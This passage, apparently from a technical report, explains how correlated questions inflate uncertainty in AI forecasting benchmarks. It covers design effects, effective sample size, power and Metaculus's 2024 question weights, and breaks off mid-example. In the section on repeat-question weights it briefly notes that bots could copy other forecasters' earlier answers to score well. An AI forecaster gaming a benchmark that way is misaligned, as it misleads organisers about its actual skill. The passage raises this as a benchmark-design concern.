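Scoring a combination question does not show whether the forecaster had the right correlation, because the two events happen only once. Combination questions also add dependence to the benchmark. The same two outcomes settle all four combinations and both original questions, so all of these forecasts belong in one cluster.

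Conditional forecasts are more efficient when the organiser can name the driver. For the 15 mpox questions, a forecaster could estimate the chance that the virus spreads widely, then each country's chance of a case if it does and if it does not. These 31 forecasts provide all the inputs for the one-driver model. Asking about every pair of countries would take 105 joint forecasts plus the 15 ordinary ones.

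Both methods require forecasts that are consistent with one another, but language models often give inconsistent ones. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about events based on stock returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against their answers, which would be zero if the probabilities were consistent. The answers were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events had richer logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times as large.

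A forecaster can give inconsistent probabilities even for a simple pair of questions. Yuan and colleagues asked a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 for the probability of each event and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (the root mean square error). Much smaller errors can distort a correlation. In the stock market example, raising the probability that both events happen from 2% to 7% weakens the correlation from −0.45 to −0.22.

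### Earlier periods

Questions about recurring data are the main exception to the problem of having only one outcome per question. If a benchmark asks whether two companies' share prices will rise over the next 30 days, a researcher can ask the same question about past 30-day periods and calculate the correlation between the answers. Ten years of data contain about 120 non-overlapping periods. If the true correlation is near zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√120, or 0.09. For questions about the next year, the same data provide only ten periods and a standard error of about 0.32.

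The estimate is more useful if the researcher compares surprises as well as raw outcomes, because two series that both follow a steady trend will often give matching answers that any forecaster could have predicted. It should also use only data from before the forecasts were due. Even then, past correlations may not last. Two countries' levels of unrest may be unrelated for a decade and then become closely linked when a war spreads across their border. The method doesn't help with one-off questions, such as whether a particular court case will succeed.

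### Nested and crossing groups

Some clusters are *nested*, meaning that they fit inside larger ones. Forecasts of one company's share price on several dates form a small cluster, which sits within a larger cluster for its industry and a still larger one for the whole stock market.

Other groups *cross*, meaning that they share some questions but neither contains the other. A question about Apple's share price in 30 days is related to one about Apple's price in 90 days because both use the same series, and to one about Microsoft's price in 30 days because both cover the same month of market news. A single set of labels cannot represent both groups unless it merges them, but two-way clustering allows for both kinds of link.

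Merging every linked pair can create clusters that are too large. If question A is linked to B and B to C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C are unrelated. In the Trump example, removal and resignation are both positively linked to early departure, but each makes the other less likely because they are alternative ways of leaving office. A long enough chain of links could join most of a benchmark into one cluster, leaving too few separate clusters to estimate the uncertainty.

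### Choosing groupings in advance

None of these methods can establish one correct set of clusters, so an organiser should report results under several. Three nested groupings cover a useful range:

| Grouping | What the questions in a cluster share | Share-price example | Gaza example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The same question or data series | One company at all resolution dates | Aid trucks in different months |
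| Medium | A specific event or condition that would affect them all | Companies in one industry | All questions that a ceasefire would affect |
| Broad | A region, market or area of policy | All US companies | All questions about the Middle East |

Fixed keys are usually enough for the narrow grouping. For the medium grouping, a language model can propose drivers and a person can check them, using prices or past data where they exist. The broad grouping can start from topics, as long as someone corrects obvious mistakes, such as solar flares grouped with hurricanes.

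If every question has the same weight, the three groupings give the same average score difference and change only its uncertainty. A lead that is clear under the broad grouping does not depend on fine judgements about which questions are related. A lead that is clear only under the narrow grouping may come from a few events that happened to favour one forecaster. The choice of grouping can matter a great deal, because the 1,499 FutureSearch questions form nearly 1,499 clusters if only duplicates count as related, but 12 if each topic is a cluster.

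Grouping questions very broadly leaves few clusters, which makes the standard error unreliable. Capponi and colleagues accept this drawback in their significance tests. They treat each month's average as a single observation, because pairs of markets within a month share contracts and news, and so they have only eight observations.

The organiser should publish the three sets of labels before any outcomes are known, along with the rules, prompts and model versions that produced them. Otherwise an analyst could try several groupings and report the one that makes a favoured result significant. Capponi and colleagues chose their methods after the events and tested many variations, so they describe their p-values as exploratory.

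Labels fixed in advance will miss drivers that nobody foresaw, such as a new pandemic. If one occurs, the organiser can add a fourth grouping that puts all the affected questions together, but should report this grouping separately and state that it was chosen after the fact.

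## Effective sample size

Once an organiser has sorted questions into clusters, the *effective sample size* measures how much evidence the questions provide. It is the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average.

### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has K clusters of m questions each, or N = Km questions. The analyst averages a quantity x, such as a paired score difference, that has variance σ² on every question. Values of x from different clusters are independent, and any two from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the *intraclass correlation*.

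The variance of the sum of all N values includes N variance terms of σ² each. Each question also has a covariance of ρσ² with the m − 1 others in its cluster, which adds N(m − 1) covariance terms. Dividing the total by N² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the questions were independent, the variance would be σ²/N, so the factor in square brackets is the design effect. The effective sample size is N divided by the design effect, so the 15 mpox questions provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The standard error is larger than it would be under independence by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

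As Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts*, the formula still holds when the correlation varies between pairs, if ρ is the average over all pairs in the cluster. For ForecastBench's share-price questions, under the earlier assumption of random daily price changes, the correlation between the outcomes on two of the eight resolution dates ranges from 0.03 (7 days and ten years) to 0.56 (three years and five years) and averages 0.24. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.24 = 2.7, so the eight outcomes are equivalent to about three independent ones.

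Effective sample size describes only the variance of an average. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting it with ρ but warns against using it in exact formulas for counts of yes-or-no results, because those formulas need a whole number of independent trials.

### Clusters of different sizes

If clusters differ in size and every question has the same weight, the design effect is 1 + (m′ − 1)ρ, where m′ is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by N. If you pick a question at random, m′ is the expected size of its cluster. This is larger than the ordinary average cluster size because big clusters contain more of the questions.

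Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give equivalent formulas for medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. They recommend allowing for unequal cluster sizes when the standard deviation of the sizes is more than 23% of their mean.

The 32 Polymarket markets in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* are clustered very unevenly, with 12 on one event and six on another. If the other 14 markets are split as evenly as possible among the remaining six events, the mean cluster size is 4, but the size-weighted mean, m′, is 6.7. Assuming a within-cluster correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 8.3 using m′, compared with 12.8 using the mean cluster size. Giving less weight to markets in large clusters could raise it to 11.9, but would also change what the average measures.

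### One question set, several effective sample sizes

The ρ in the formula must be the correlation of the quantity being averaged, which may be the outcome, one forecaster's score, or the paired difference between two forecasters' scores. These quantities can have very different correlations on the same questions.

A hypothetical benchmark has 50 clusters of ten questions, each cluster about a different war. In each war, a ceasefire would make five of the events, such as a prisoner exchange, more likely and the other five, such as an air strike, less likely. Each event of the first type has a 30% chance of happening, and each event of the second type has a 70% chance. Two events in the same cluster have a correlation of 0.5 if they are of the same type and −0.5 if they are of different types.

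Forecaster A gives the true probabilities. Forecaster B thinks a ceasefire is less likely than A does, and gives 20% to a prisoner exchange and 80% to an air strike. Forecaster C is ten points above A on every question, and gives 40% to the prisoner exchange and 80% to the air strike.

| Quantity in the average | Average ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) | −0.06 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
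| A's Brier score | 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 |
| A's score minus B's | 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 |
| A's score minus C's | −0.06 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

A ceasefire turns some answers from no to yes and about as many from yes to no, so the share of yes answers varies less than it would with independent questions. But it tends to worsen A's score on all ten questions and to improve it relative to B's on all ten. Relative to C's, it improves A's score on five questions and worsens it on the other five. The 500 questions therefore provide much more evidence for comparing A with C than for comparing A with B.

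In real data, ρ for a single forecaster's score also reflects lasting differences in difficulty between clusters. For school maths problems built from shared templates, Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a ρ of 0.74 for a model's success rate on a single attempt and 0.28 for its chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts. The same paper found that ρ for coding tasks from shared software projects ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of AI systems. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), which tests AI forecasts made at several dates in the same prediction markets, reports a ρ of 0.008 for one model and 0.141 for another.

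Using the wrong ρ can lead to the wrong conclusion about a leaderboard. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, has about 45 questions per underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9 for each model's accuracy. The resulting design effect of about 40 reduces more than 5,000 questions to an effective sample size of about 130 and widens a model's 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that its top three models, which are within a point of one another, cannot be separated statistically. That may be true, but the wide intervals do not establish it, because the models answered the same questions and the comparison depends on the variance and ρ of their paired differences.

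### The ceiling on evidence

If an organiser keeps adding questions about the same K drivers, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ but never exceeds it. The table shows the effective sample size of 500 questions, with the ceiling K/ρ in brackets.

| Clusters | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clusters of 5 | 417 (2,000) | 278 (500) | 167 (200) |
| 20 clusters of 25 | 227 (400) | 86 (100) | 38 (40) |
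| 5 clusters of 100 | 84 (100) | 24 (25) | 10 (10) |

A weak correlation in large clusters can reduce the effective sample size more than a strong one in small clusters. If 500 questions form five clusters of 100 with a ρ of 0.05, the effective sample size is 84, compared with 167 if they form 100 clusters of five with a ρ of 0.5.

Bay and Yearick show that a cluster reaches half its maximum effective sample size at (1 − ρ)/ρ questions, or four questions when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.1, the tenth question about a driver adds about as much as a quarter of an independent question, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth of one.

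The formula can also be solved for the number of questions needed to reach a target effective sample size. A cluster needs e(1 − ρ)/(1 − eρ) questions to be worth e independent ones, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives for human ratings of AI answers. With 20 drivers and a ρ of 0.2, an effective sample size of 80 takes 320 questions, 90 takes 720, and 100 cannot be reached with any number of questions.

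*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) uses the ceiling as a quick check. The number of clusters must be greater than ρ times the sample size that a study would need with independent observations. The paper's example is a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each of two groups. Independent observations would require 385 women per group. If ρ is 0.005, the product is about 2, so 20 teams are enough. If ρ is 0.07, the product is 27, so the trial would have too few teams, however many women each team recruited.

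### Estimating ρ

The usual estimate compares how much cluster averages differ with how much questions differ inside a cluster. For K clusters of m questions, the analyst calculates two quantities:

- **Between-cluster mean square (MSB):** m times the variance of the K cluster averages.
- **Within-cluster mean square (MSW):** the variance of the values around their own cluster's average, pooled over all clusters.

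If clusters share nothing, both have the same expected value. If they share a driver with variance σ_b², the expected MSB is larger by mσ_b². The share of the total variance that lies between clusters is ρ, and the estimate is

ρ = (MSB − MSW) ÷ [MSB + (m − 1)MSW].

Suppose two forecasters answer 200 questions in 20 clusters of ten, and their average paired Brier difference is 0.020. If MSB is 0.028 and MSW is 0.008, the estimate of ρ is (0.028 − 0.008) ÷ (0.028 + 9 × 0.008) = 0.2. The design effect is 2.8 and the effective sample size is 71.

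This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the variance of only 20 cluster averages. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for calculating a confidence interval for ρ. Here the method gives a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.40, so the effective sample size could be from about 45 to 110. With five clusters of ten and the same mean squares, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.74. Both intervals assume that the values are normally distributed, which paired score differences often are not.

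The estimate also tends to be slightly too low and can be negative. Bay and Yearick recommend replacing negative estimates with zero. A negative ρ can be real for paired differences, as in the comparison of A with C, but zero is the cautious choice when there are few clusters.

Earlier results can help estimate ρ. Qiu estimated it from a separate set of maths problems and used it to widen the ordinary 95% intervals for 100 problems from only ten templates. The share of intervals that contained the true score rose from 54% to 93%. But a small pilot may not be enough. With a pilot of problems from six original questions, Qiu's predictions of how much scores would vary were mostly between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 original questions, they were mostly within 16%. Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2015) conclude in *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?*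 that pilots of medical trials are usually too small to estimate ρ precisely enough. A forecasting benchmark can estimate ρ from its past rounds, but an estimate from one pair of forecasters may not suit another pair that disagrees about different things.

A high estimate of ρ does not prove that questions share a hidden driver. Qiu grouped maths problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the ordinary intervals worked well without correction. In forecasting, one model may be better at economics and another at sport. If every round has the same mix of topics, that lasting difference does not make the overall comparison less certain.

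### How many questions to ask about each driver

Finding a new independent driver usually takes more work than writing another question about an existing one. Let a new driver cost D and each question cost q, so that K drivers with m questions each cost K(D + mq). For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is proportional to

(D + mq) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on m. One is mqρ, which grows with m, and the other is D(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of questions per driver is

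m = √[(D/q) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a driver costs ten times as much as a question and ρ is 0.2, the best number is about six. With a budget of 1,000 times the cost of a question, the organiser could choose between these designs:

| Questions per driver | Drivers | Total questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 62 | 372 | 186 |
| 25 | 28 | 700 | 121 |

The design with 25 questions per driver has almost twice as many questions as the one with six, but it provides a third less evidence. The best number of questions per driver rises to about 14 if ρ is 0.05 and falls to about three if ρ is 0.5. The formula assumes that more drivers are available at the same price, but an organiser who needs results within three months may not find enough independent events.

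### Power, counted in clusters

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference when there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the analyst replaces each cluster with its average paired difference, the clusters become the independent observations, and the number required is about

K = 7.85 × (variance of the cluster averages) ÷ (true difference)².

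The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power. For paired data, Rutterford and colleagues suggest adding two clusters to the number given by formulas of this kind, because the normal approximation is poor when there are few clusters.

In the example with 20 clusters of ten, the variance of the cluster averages is 0.028/10 = 0.0028. Detecting a true difference of 0.020 therefore requires 55 + 2 = 57 clusters, or 570 questions. The 200-question benchmark has less than 40% power to detect this difference, and adding more questions about the same 20 drivers could not raise the power much above 50%. An analyst who treated the questions as independent would wrongly calculate that 196 were enough.

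Published power calculations for AI forecasting use different units. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* counts markets, and finds that 65 are enough to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, but that detecting the smallest effect it observed, 0.19, would take about 215. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which studies whether AI models forecast better after seeing one another's answers, treats 202 Metaculus questions as independent. In one of its comparisons, the smallest change in log score it could detect with 80% power was 0.023. If the questions came in clusters of five with a ρ of 0.2, the smallest detectable change would rise to 0.031.

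*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, calculates that detecting simulated advantages of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions. Any dependence the calculation leaves out would increase those numbers in proportion to the design effect.

A study with many clusters is also less sensitive to a wrong guess about ρ. In *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005) considered trials planned for 80% power assuming a ρ of 0.005 when the true value was 0.01. Power fell to 70.8% with five clusters per group, but only to 77.7% with 20. The loss is greater with few clusters because each cluster must be larger, and the design effect multiplies any error in ρ by the cluster size minus one.

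### Tipping-point analysis

Readers of a published comparison often have only an estimate and its 95% interval, with no way to calculate ρ. *Tipping-point analysis* finds how much extra variance would make the result lose statistical significance. If the interval is roughly symmetric, with half-width h, an extra design effect of F widens it to h√F on either side. The interval just reaches zero when h√F equals the size of the estimate, so

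F = (estimate ÷ h)².

In the invented comparison, the ordinary standard error is 0.10/√200 = 0.0071, so the result is 0.020 ± 0.0139 and the tipping point is a design effect of 2.1. A correlation (ρ) of 0.12 would produce that design effect in clusters of ten, as would a ρ of only 0.01 in clusters of 100.

The estimated ρ for these data was 0.2, which gives a design effect of 2.8 and a corrected interval of about −0.003 to 0.043, so the result is no longer significant. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the interval for ρ includes values below 0.12, where the result would still be significant using 1.96 standard errors. But with only 20 clusters, the test should use 2.09 standard errors. The result then loses significance at a design effect of 1.8, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.09, right at the bottom of the interval for ρ.

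A two-sided p-value is enough for the same calculation. The tipping point is 1.7 for a p-value of 0.01 and 2.8 for a p-value of 0.001. Twenty clusters of 25 questions with a ρ of 0.2 have a design effect of 5.8, which would make both results non-significant. A difference of 0.10 ± 0.02 would remain significant because its tipping point is 25.

If the published interval already accounts for some dependence, such as that between repeated forecasts on the same question, the tipping point applies only to any additional dependence.

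## Scoring groups of related questions

An organiser who has grouped related questions still has two separate decisions to make: how much each question counts towards the average score, and how to calculate the uncertainty in that average. Giving the 15 mpox questions less weight changes the average, while allowing for their correlation in the standard error changes only the interval around it. Metaculus's 2024 proposal uses one set of weights for both purposes, which works only if the weights match the real correlations.

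### What each average measures

Suppose a benchmark has the 15 mpox questions and 60 unrelated ones. If every question has the same weight, the average estimates a forecaster's lead on a question picked at random, and mpox makes up 20% of the score. If the organiser had asked about 30 countries, mpox would have made up a third. A topic's weight in the score therefore depends on how many questions someone happened to write about it.

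If every cluster has the same weight, the average estimates the lead on a randomly chosen driver. The mpox group then makes up 1/61 of the average, however many countries it covers. Partial weights fall between these two extremes.

The choice can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose forecaster A's true Brier score is 0.06 better than B's on each mpox question but 0.01 worse on each of the others.

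| Weighting | Weight of each mpox question | Mpox share of the score | A's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per question | 1 | 20% | +0.004 |
| Partial | 0.25 | 6% | −0.006 |
| Equal per cluster | 0.067 | 2% | −0.009 |

This reversal is not due to chance, and adding more questions in the same proportions would not remove it. A health agency that needs forecasts for each country might reasonably prefer the first average. The third is better suited to a benchmark of general forecasting ability, although the result depends on how the organiser groups the questions into clusters.

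### One score for the combined outcome

Another option is to score the cluster as a single question. The *joint log score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the exact combination of answers that occurred. Fifteen yes-or-no questions have 32,768 possible combinations, but the forecaster doesn't have to enter a probability for each, because the 31 forecasts in the one-driver model imply them all.

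Two forecasters both give every country a 20% chance of reporting a case, but one treats the countries as independent and the other uses the one-driver model from the earlier example. If the organiser scores each country separately, the two always tie. Under joint scoring, their scores can differ greatly. The first forecaster gives a 3.5% chance that no country reports a case, while the second gives 37% and so scores 2.35 higher if that happens. If exactly four countries report cases, the first scores 3.9 higher, because the one-driver model puts most of its probability on either very few or many countries reporting cases.

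A joint score therefore also tests whether a forecaster understands how the outcomes move together. It produces one observation per cluster, so dependence inside the cluster no longer distorts the standard error. But it does not limit the cluster's influence. If a forecaster treats the countries as independent, the joint log score equals the sum of the 15 separate log scores, so the organiser still has to decide how much weight to give the cluster.

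Metaculus now uses a form of joint scoring for many logically linked outcomes. Since early 2025 it has asked the bots numeric and multiple-choice questions directly, instead of splitting them all into yes-or-no questions. One numeric question can replace a set of yes-or-no questions about different thresholds, and one multiple-choice question can replace a set about rival outcomes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, multiple-choice questions use the ordinary log score, while numeric questions use the forecaster's probability density at the true value.

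Changing the format also changes the skill that the benchmark tests. In 2024, even the best bots gave inconsistent answers to logically related questions, and a single probability distribution rules out many of those inconsistencies. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that the bot team trailed the professionals by 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions and 32.9 on multiple-choice questions, though there were only 17 multiple-choice questions. Joint scoring is harder to apply to the mpox questions about different countries, because any combination of answers is possible and forecasters would have to specify how the answers are related.

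### Setting weights before the outcomes

A fixed weight does not affect a forecaster's incentive to be honest. Multiplying a strictly proper score by a positive constant does not change which forecast has the best expected score, and neither does adding the scores from other questions. A forecaster therefore maximises the expected total by giving an honest probability on every question, even if the outcomes are strongly correlated.

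This is no longer true if the weight depends on what happens. Suppose the organiser will cut the weight of each mpox question to 0.25 if the virus spreads widely, but leave it at 1 if the virus stays contained. In the earlier example, there is a 16% chance that the virus spreads widely and the country has a case, and a 4% chance that it spreads widely and the country has none. The chances that the virus stays contained are 4% with a case in the country and 76% without one. After weighting, a yes counts for 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.08, and a no counts for 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.76 = 0.77. Under both the Brier and log scores, the best forecast is now 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.77), or 9%, although the true chance is 20%.

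Questions that settle early can cause the same problem. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions asking whether various events will occur within ten years, each with a 20% chance spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about two will have resolved yes, and none can have resolved no. A leaderboard based only on settled questions would rank a forecaster who said 50% above one who correctly said 20%. To avoid this in its 2024 analysis, Metaculus left out each question until its scheduled resolution date.

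With fixed weights, honest forecasts still maximize the expected total score, but tournament prizes can reward exaggeration. Metaculus pays prizes in proportion to the square of a forecaster's total score, if that total is positive. Squaring rewards a more variable total as well as a higher average. Metaculus calls the system "essentially proper" only for a tournament with enough independent questions.

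### The weights Metaculus proposed in 2024

Metaculus started from the principle that 100 identical questions should count as one, with a weight of 1/100 each. An unrelated question has a weight of 1. Metaculus proposed two formulas for some of the questions between these extremes and used its own judgement for the rest.

The first formula, for repeated questions, gives the original a weight of 1, the first repeat ½, the second ⅓ and so on. Ten versions of a question have a total weight of 2.9, and 100 versions have 5.2, so the formula does not satisfy the principle for exact duplicates. Metaculus intended it for questions worth asking again because circumstances have changed. It also reduced the weight because bots could copy other forecasters' earlier answers to a repeated question. That is a reason to think a repeat tests less skill, whether or not its outcome is correlated with the original's.

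The second formula applies to groups of N logically related questions, such as several thresholds for the same number. Each has a weight of

w = log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1).

For three questions, this gives log₂(4) ÷ 4 = 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. For 15 questions, it gives log₂(16) ÷ 16 = 0.25 each, or 3.75 in total.

If the total weight represents the group's effective sample size, the design-effect formula gives the correlation it implies:

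ρ = (N ÷ total weight − 1) ÷ (N − 1).

The last column of the table shows the effective sample size if the correlation were 0.5 in every group.

| Questions in group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 1.88 |
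| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The formula assumes that two related questions are almost duplicates but that the questions in a group of 64 are only weakly correlated. There is no general reason for correlation to fall as an organiser adds questions. The group's total weight also grows without limit, whereas with a constant correlation of 0.5, a group would never count for more than two questions. The formula would give the mpox questions a total weight of 3.75, more than twice the effective sample size of 1.7 in the earlier example.

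Information theory suggests one reading of the formula. Three thresholds divide the possible values into four ranges, so the three questions have only four possible combinations of answers. The outcome therefore provides at most log₂(4) = 2 bits of information. In general, N thresholds provide at most log₂(N + 1) bits, slightly more than the total weight. This reasoning does not apply to the mpox countries, which have far more than 16 possible combinations. The number of bits also measures how much the outcome reveals, not how precisely the outcome distinguishes two forecasters.

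Metaculus claimed only that the formula was reasonable for small groups, and the largest group in its tournament had six questions. It used its judgement for questions that were similar but neither repeated nor logically related, such as Trump's and Harris's favourability ratings on two dates. About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so a set of 100 questions counted as roughly 70.

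### Effect on the 2024 leaderboard

Metaculus recalculated the bot leaderboard of 22 September 2024 with these weights. Its own bot mf-bot-1, which used GPT-4o with a single prompt, rose from 13th to 6th. The bot had lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, and the weights counted the three together as 1.5 questions. RyansAGI, a bot by Metaculus employee Ryan Beck, fell from 18th to 36th even though it had forecast on more than 100 questions.

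Metaculus took these changes as evidence that considerable noise remained even after 100 questions. That is plausible, since three questions on one subject could help move a bot seven places. But the changes do not show that the weighted ranking is more accurate. To test that, an organiser could calculate both rankings from one set of questions and see which better predicts the bots' results on a later, unrelated set.

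Metaculus also expects the two rankings to converge as the number of questions grows. They will converge if each bot is equally good at weighted and unweighted questions. If some bots are better at subjects that tend to produce large groups, the difference will remain, as it does between A and B in the example above.

### The weighted t-test

To compare a bot with the professionals, Metaculus calculated the weighted average of their paired score differences and the weighted standard deviation, s. If W is the sum of the weights, its standard error is

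s ÷ √W.

The test then finds the critical t value using W − 1 degrees of freedom. At that point in the tournament, a bot that had answered every question shared with the professionals had a W of 47.

The absolute sizes of the weights matter as well as their relative sizes, because doubling every weight would leave the weighted average unchanged but shrink its standard error by 29%. The weights therefore need a scale on which 1 represents one independent question.

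Metaculus's formula assumes that the weighted average has a variance of σ²/W, which is exactly right when each question's weight w is 1 divided by its group's design effect. A group of N questions with correlation ρ adds σ²w²N[1 + (N − 1)ρ] to the variance of the weighted total, where σ² is the variance of one score difference. The bracketed term is the design effect, so with these weights the group adds σ²Nw, which is σ² times its total weight. Adding up all the groups gives σ²W, and dividing by W² gives σ²/W for the weighted average. These weights also give the most precise average if the forecaster's true lead is the same on every question.

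The next table shows the formula's results for the benchmark of 15 mpox questions and 60 unrelated ones. Each of the 75 score differences has a standard deviation of 0.16. The mpox differences are either uncorrelated or have the correlation of 0.56 from the earlier example.

| Weight of each mpox question | Metaculus's standard error | True value if ρ = 0.56 | True value if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
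| 1 | 0.0185 | 0.0296 | 0.0185 |
| 0.25 | 0.0200 | 0.0207 | 0.0196 |
| 0.11 (1 ÷ design effect) | 0.0204 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 |
| 0.067 (1 ÷ 15) | 0.0205 | 0.0204 | 0.0203 |

The weight of 0.25 is more than twice the ideal weight, but the standard error is only slightly too small because most of the benchmark's questions are unrelated. If the whole benchmark consisted of groups like the mpox one, the same weights would make the standard error a third too small.

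### Why Kish's formula does not measure dependence

Survey statisticians often use a formula from Leslie Kish to calculate the effective sample size of a weighted average:

n = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

This formula measures how much precision an average loses because some observations count more than others. If all the weights are equal, the average loses no precision and n is the number of observations. The formula assumes that the observations are independent, so it doesn't account for drivers that forecasting questions share.

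Kish's formula measures only how uneven the weights are. For 100 identical questions with a weight of 1/100 each, it gives 1² ÷ (100 × 0.0001) = 100, although they provide only as much evidence as one question. For the 15 mpox questions alone, it gives 15 whatever their common weight. For a set like Metaculus's, with 40 questions at a weight of 1 and 60 at 0.5, it gives 89, while Metaculus's test would count 70. Neither number is calculated from the outcomes or the scores, but Metaculus's total at least reflects someone's judgement about correlation, which Kish's formula removes.

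### The weighted bootstrap

Metaculus checked its t-test with a weighted bootstrap, which draws W questions instead of the usual N and selects each with probability proportional to its weight. Every drawn score then counts equally.

For mf-bot-3, a bot based on Claude, the t-test gave an interval of [−14, 28] for its lead over the professionals. The bootstrap gave [−8.2, 20.6], which is about a third narrower. This gap is too large to be explained by the t-test being more conservative, as Metaculus described it. When the bootstrap draws W scores from a distribution with standard deviation s, their average has a standard error of s/√W, the same as in the t-test. With a W of 47, the t-test's larger critical value would widen its interval by only about 3%.

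Drawing the full number of questions instead of W would make the bootstrap interval too narrow, but only by about a sixth, given the average weight of about 0.7 in Metaculus's analysis. Fat tails are not an obvious explanation either, because both methods use the same scores, including the extreme ones.

The two intervals for another bot, SynapseSeer, are even harder to reconcile. It had a W of only 5, and its intervals were [−115, 130] by the t-test and [−4, 10] by the bootstrap. With so few questions, the t-test interval should be roughly one and a half times as wide as the bootstrap interval, but it is more than 17 times as wide. At least one of the calculations or reported intervals probably does not match Metaculus's description. For mf-bot-3, both intervals include zero, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion that its lead was not significant. Metaculus chose the more cautious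 method, the t-test, as its standard.

### The objection that weights are subjective

Metaculus concedes that reasonable people might disagree about how strongly questions are correlated, and that it knows of no fully objective way to set weights. It argues that assigning weights is still much better than treating related questions as independent. Giving every question a weight of 1 is also a judgement, because it assumes the questions are uncorrelated.

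The table of standard errors supports this reply on precision. If the mpox differences have a correlation of 0.56, giving those questions full weight makes the true standard error 45% larger than it is with the ideal weights. If the differences are independent, cutting the weight to 0.25 makes it only 6% larger, and cutting it to 1/15 makes it 10% larger. Rough weights therefore protect against strong correlation, with little loss of precision if the differences turn out to be independent.

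The reply is weaker when the same weights determine statistical significance, because weights that are right for one pair of forecasters may be wrong for another. An organiser can avoid this problem by using the weights only for the score and using the results of whole clusters to estimate the score's uncertainty separately. Publishing the rankings with and without weights would show readers how much the rankings depend on the organiser's judgement.

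### Weights in FutureEval in 2026

Metaculus still ranks bots by the weighted sum of their *Peer scores*, which compare a bot's log score on each question with those of the other participants. A missed question counts as zero. Metaculus typically changes a question's weight when the question is highly correlated with others in the tournament, especially within a group, and shows any weight other than 1 on the question's page. Its FAQ does not give a formula, so the 2024 formulas may no longer apply.

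The weights made little difference in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the same ten bots came top on the bot-only questions when the weights were removed, with only the 8th and 10th swapping places. The weights therefore did not affect which bots faced the professionals.

*Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that Metaculus had stopped reducing weights in the comparison with the professionals by early 2025. This is partly justified. The shared questions in spring 2026 were a random third of the full set, so each had on average only about a third as many related questions alongside it. Numeric and multiple-choice questions have also replaced some of the old groups. But neither change removes the dependence between separate questions that share a driver. With the same average weight as in 2024, the 99 shared questions would count as about 69, and the interval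 would be about 20% wider.

Metaculus (2026) planned 300 to 500 questions for the summer 2026 tournament and no new question types "or other similar changes", but did not mention question weights. FutureEval also has a separate leaderboard that compares AI models across most open Metaculus questions, based on differences in log scores between pairs of models. Metaculus's description of this method does not mention question weights either.

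## Standard errors and bootstraps that keep related questions together

An organiser who has grouped related questions into clusters can estimate the uncertainty of a score difference directly from the results in each cluster. This requires no weights or estimate of ρ, because the results already reflect how much one forecaster's leads on related questions vary together.

### The clustered standard error

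Let d be the paired score difference on one question and d̄ its average over all n questions. The *cluster-robust variance* of the average is

variance of d̄ = (1/n²) × Σ (sum of d − d̄ within a cluster)²,

where Σ adds up the clusters. Its square root is the *clustered standard error*. The ordinary formula squares each deviation separately, while this one adds up the deviations in a cluster before squaring.

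Suppose six questions form three clusters, and forecaster B's average lead over A is 0.03.

| Cluster | Differences | Deviations from 0.03 | Sum of deviations | Sum, squared | Deviations squared separately |
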